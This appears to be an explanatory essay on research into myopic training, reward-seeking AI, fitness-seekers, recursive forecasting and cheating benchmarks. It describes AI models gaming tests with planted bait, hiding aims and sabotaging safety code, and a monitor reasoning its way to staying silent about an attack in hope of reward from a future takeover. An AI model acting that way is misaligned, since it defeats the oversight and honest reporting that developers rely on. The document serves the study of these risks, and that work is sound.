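The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute and store each one in advance. With p = 0.01, a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary network stored them anyway and had a normalised error of 0.096. The myopically trained network had an error of 1.10, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

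Real text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters:

| Version of GPT-2 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, reading the ordinary network's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, so most of the useful information was breadcrumbs. The ordinary network gives up only an estimated 0.02 in accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones (third row). The myopic network was slightly better at the start of a text and fell behind as the text grew longer.

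Larger models lost more from myopic training. In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap increased with size up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters). The Pythia models had already been trained in the ordinary way before the experiment, so switching methods may have caused part of the gap. janus described the same trend in informal experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but had no figures and warned against treating it as strong evidence. Today's leading models are much larger, so GPT-2's small gap is a poor guide to theirs.

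### Planning a text and influencing the world

In 2025 Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming verse. The model first chose rhyming words and then built each line to lead up to them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*. When the researchers altered the chosen words, the model wrote an entirely different poem.

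A project report on Manifund, a research funding site, pointed out that this evidence came from a single prompt. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) followed up in *What's the plan?* with much simpler techniques that they could apply to many models. By steering a model's internal activations, they could change which rhyme it produced or which answer it gave to a question. The experiments cost only $600 to $800 in computing.

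Language models therefore plan some of their text in advance. That differs from choosing an output for its effects, as Caspar Oesterheld showed with a toy model in a comment on janus's post. The toy model has a shared part that reads a number x, and two output parts. The first must give the x-th Fibonacci number and the second must give the next one, but only the first is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers. For x = 10, the correct outputs are 55 and 89. The first part could make the second part's task easier by outputting 55.0000000000034, whose last two digits are the previous Fibonacci number, 34. The second part would then only have to add 34 to 55.

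Training won't teach this trick, because the second part receives the correct 55 from the training data, whatever the first part wrote. The shared part does learn to prepare information for both outputs, and choosing a rhyme early is a harmless example of this. Such preparation makes the model's predictions more accurate, but training doesn't reward the model for writing something now to make later text easier to predict.

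Reinforcement learning removes this protection because the model trains on text it wrote itself, and its early tokens get credit for rewards they helped bring about.

### Fitness-seekers

A model might learn from such training to aim for reward itself. In *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that reward is only one of a family of plausible aims. A fitness-seeker's aim is to be selected by training and by developers, or to achieve something closely tied to selection, such as a high score.

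The usual reward-seeker aims for a high reward in the current episode. A return-on-the-action seeker aims for a high discounted return for its current action alone. A deployment influence-seeker aims to be the one doing the work after release, even if that means giving up reward now.

Mallen considers these aims at least as plausible as scheming, his term for deceptive alignment. A schemer has to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its own goal. During training it always does, so the check never changes the schemer's behaviour and may fade. Cohen and Hutter made a similar argument about treacherous imitators. Mallen also allows for a third outcome, a "kludge" of narrower drives that together happen to score well, and says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

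The danger from an ordinary reward-seeker depends on how long it thinks its episode lasts. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. If developers reward a model separately for admitting that it cheated, the admission is its own episode, and the model gains nothing by hiding the cheating. For the same reason, a reward-seeker that monitors a copy of itself would probably report the copy's misbehaviour. But if a reward-seeker treats its whole deployment as one episode, seizing control could be the surest way to get a high reward.

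Reward-seekers should also be fairly easy to notice at first. In what Mallen calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers may then decide not to release it, but it may instead suspect a trick and decline. An influence-seeker would decline anyway, to avoid exposure. Developers who keep training against every reward-seeker they catch could therefore end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer.

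### Agents that care about one action

If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and training doesn't discount it, every action has the same return. A return-on-the-action seeker then behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker. The two behave differently when actions receive separate scores, as they do under MONA. In the earlier example of writing tests and then a program, an agent that seeks the highest total score writes trivial tests, while one that seeks only the score for its current step writes genuine ones. MONA therefore favours return-on-the-action seekers over ordinary reward-seekers, although Mallen notes that it could also produce a kludge.

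He thinks such an agent might be less likely to take over because a single action is almost never enough to do it. The agent would need many actions that work together, yet it chooses each one only for that action's own return. Suppose ten actions together capture the system that hands out rewards. At the last step, the agent can set any rewards it likes, but rewarding the first nine actions adds nothing to the return of the tenth. If the agent foresees this at the earlier steps, it has no reason to take those nine actions. Philosophers know this problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver for a lift but has no reason to pay after reaching town. At each step, the agent would also prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to other steps.

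Mallen does not find this very reassuring. Once an agent controls the reward system, it gives up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, so caring slightly about other actions would be enough to sustain the bargain. Superrational reasoning, which Xu and Hubinger worried about in myopic agents, could have the same effect. Mallen also finds these agents less plausible if each action is a single token, because a model can do only limited computation per token.

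His proposal may help with competitiveness. After MONA training, developers could set the approval to zero for real tasks and tell the model they had done so. The final reward would again apply to every action, so the agent should be as useful as an ordinary reward-seeker. But at each action, the agent would then also have an incentive to further any long plan that cheats the final score, which MONA was designed to discourage. The only remaining safety benefit would be the difficulty of colluding across actions.

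Real models will probably have mixed motives, and their short-sighted ones may not last. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026), Mallen argues that an agent has little reason to preserve a goal such as "maximise current reward", but does have reason to preserve an ambitious long-term goal. If one copy of a model acquires an ambitious goal during deployment, it might spread the goal to other copies through shared memory, messages or code. A model that developers correctly judged to be short-sighted at release could therefore become long-sighted later.

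### Distant incentives

An agent can be short-sighted about steps but not about time. It may consider only the reward for its current action, but give that reward the same weight even if it arrives ten years later. Such an agent could respond to people or AI systems that have no part in its training.

Suppose a model is monitoring another AI and expects a reward of 1 for reporting an attack. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that the attacker will eventually take over, find a record of this moment, and award it 100 for having stayed silent. Silence has an expected reward of 5, so the model stays silent. The attacker doesn't have to make an offer. Mallen thinks a capable model could work out for itself that whoever ends up in power would need very few resources to reward past helpers.

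A future AI could also run simulations of the monitor's situation and reward the monitor for staying silent in them. A monitor that can't tell whether it is in a simulation may then act as the simulator wants. This exploits the anthropic uncertainty that Xu and Hubinger had described, and Carlsmith has raised the same possibility. An agent that responds to such incentives may behave like a schemer even though it wants only reward for its current actions. Mallen calls the argument plausible but quite uncertain.

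A model might be indifferent to distant rewards because its training rewards always arrived soon after it acted. Developers could encourage this indifference in monitors by deleting the records of their decisions so that nobody can reward those particular decisions later, although this would not prevent someone from simulating the monitors.

Another remedy is to satiate the agent by credibly giving it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. If the monitor wants no more than 1 point, a guaranteed 1 point is better for it than a 5% chance of 100. Mallen warns that satiation could make a model less useful or strengthen any ambitious aims it also has.

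Developers could also try to make the agent respond only to incentives they set. One proposal is to train copies of the agent in situations that look identical but have reward functions designed by different people, then deploy only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. Developers could also check a model's written reasoning for thoughts about outside rewards. Mallen's analysis of these risks and remedies rests on argument, and he calls it inherently speculative.

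### Long forecasts from short ones

A model that ignores distant rewards is harder to bribe, but has no incentive to try hard on questions that take a long time to settle. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* described a hypothetical model, Requiem, that makes excellent one-month forecasts. Its three-month forecasts are more polished but less accurate because, in training, a grader scored them immediately by how good they looked.

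The proposed solution is to ask Requiem each month what it will predict the next month. Here is how this might work for an election in November, with invented probabilities that a candidate will win:

| Date | What the model predicts | Its answer | Compared with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its own answer on 7 September | 60% | 55% | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | Its own answer on 7 October | 55% | 70% | 0.0225 |
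| 7 October | Whether the candidate wins | 70% | She wins (100%) | 0.09 |

The model's objective never has to extend more than a month ahead. In October, its best answer is its honest probability. In September, its best answer is the average of the answers it might give in October, which is its honest probability in September. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model can predict an error in a later answer, it will have an incentive to avoid that error when it gives that answer.

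The scheme resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning that moves each estimate towards the next one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Here V(s) is the August estimate, V(s′) is the September one, and α is the size of the correction. There is no intermediate reward r and no discounting, so the correction depends only on the difference between the two estimates. Redwood Research mainly wants to draw out an ability the model already has, so explaining the rules might be enough, provided the model believes the developers will follow them.

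Only the last forecast is checked against the world, so the whole chain of forecasts depends on who controls that check. If the model expects misaligned AI systems to be handing out rewards by November, its October answer will be whatever they would reward, and its earlier answers will predict that answer. The method is therefore unsuitable for predicting an AI takeover. A steady bias can also accumulate. If each answer adds 3 points of optimism and the model expects the next one to do the same, the August answer will be 9 points too high. Training on the monthly errors should reduce this bias.

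A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If several AI companies ask whether their rivals will speed up and the forecast is yes, all of them may speed up in response.

Redwood Research also warns against training another AI to produce good forecasts, because that AI might learn to tamper with the final measurement. This is a problem for any attempt to use such forecasts as the approval in MONA. No experiments have tested the proposal, so it is not yet known whether a real short-sighted model would respond as intended.

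### Measuring whether models seek reward

It is easier to measure how often models cheat than why they do it. CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of task and plants bait in each, such as a file that contains a solution. The instructions don't forbid using the bait. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), every model tested in the first round used it, at rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, and that the next-lowest rate was 39%. On a different test by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

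Infobae describes a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein when it found another agent's designs. The model wrote that looking at them would be wrong, then opened the file. Several motives could explain this, but ignorance of what the task required could not. Cheating rates also vary greatly by task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated 5% of the time on some game tasks and 100% of the time on knowledge work such as writing reports. A single drive for reward would probably produce more even rates, so the model's motives look more like a kludge, unless the bait in the games was less useful.

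In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether models are motivated by reward. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related dangers. They gave models contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards and compared how the models behaved, because a model that cares about its grader should change its behaviour when those beliefs change. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions if they believe it will earn more reward. This is more direct evidence for Mallen's view than how often models cheat. But it doesn't establish whether a model cares about one action, a whole episode or its later influence, and Mallen's predictions depend on that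 difference.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to hide its aims and tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself. When the training prompts said that cheating was allowed, the other misbehaviour fell sharply.

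A later experiment found a narrower effect. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst tasks they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks but was no worse than the regular model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

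That pattern fits an agent that wants a good grade better than one that generally wants to do harm. It also fits a simpler habit of dropping the usual limits whenever a task looks like a test. Because Anthropic deliberately chose the worst tasks, the experiment can't be used to estimate how often normal training has this effect.

Developers usually follow such training with safety training. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant tentatively concluded that safety training can undo or at least mask a drive towards reward, and that more reinforcement learning probably brings it back. Another agreed, and thought the biggest open question was how much safety training removes the drive rather than just hiding it.
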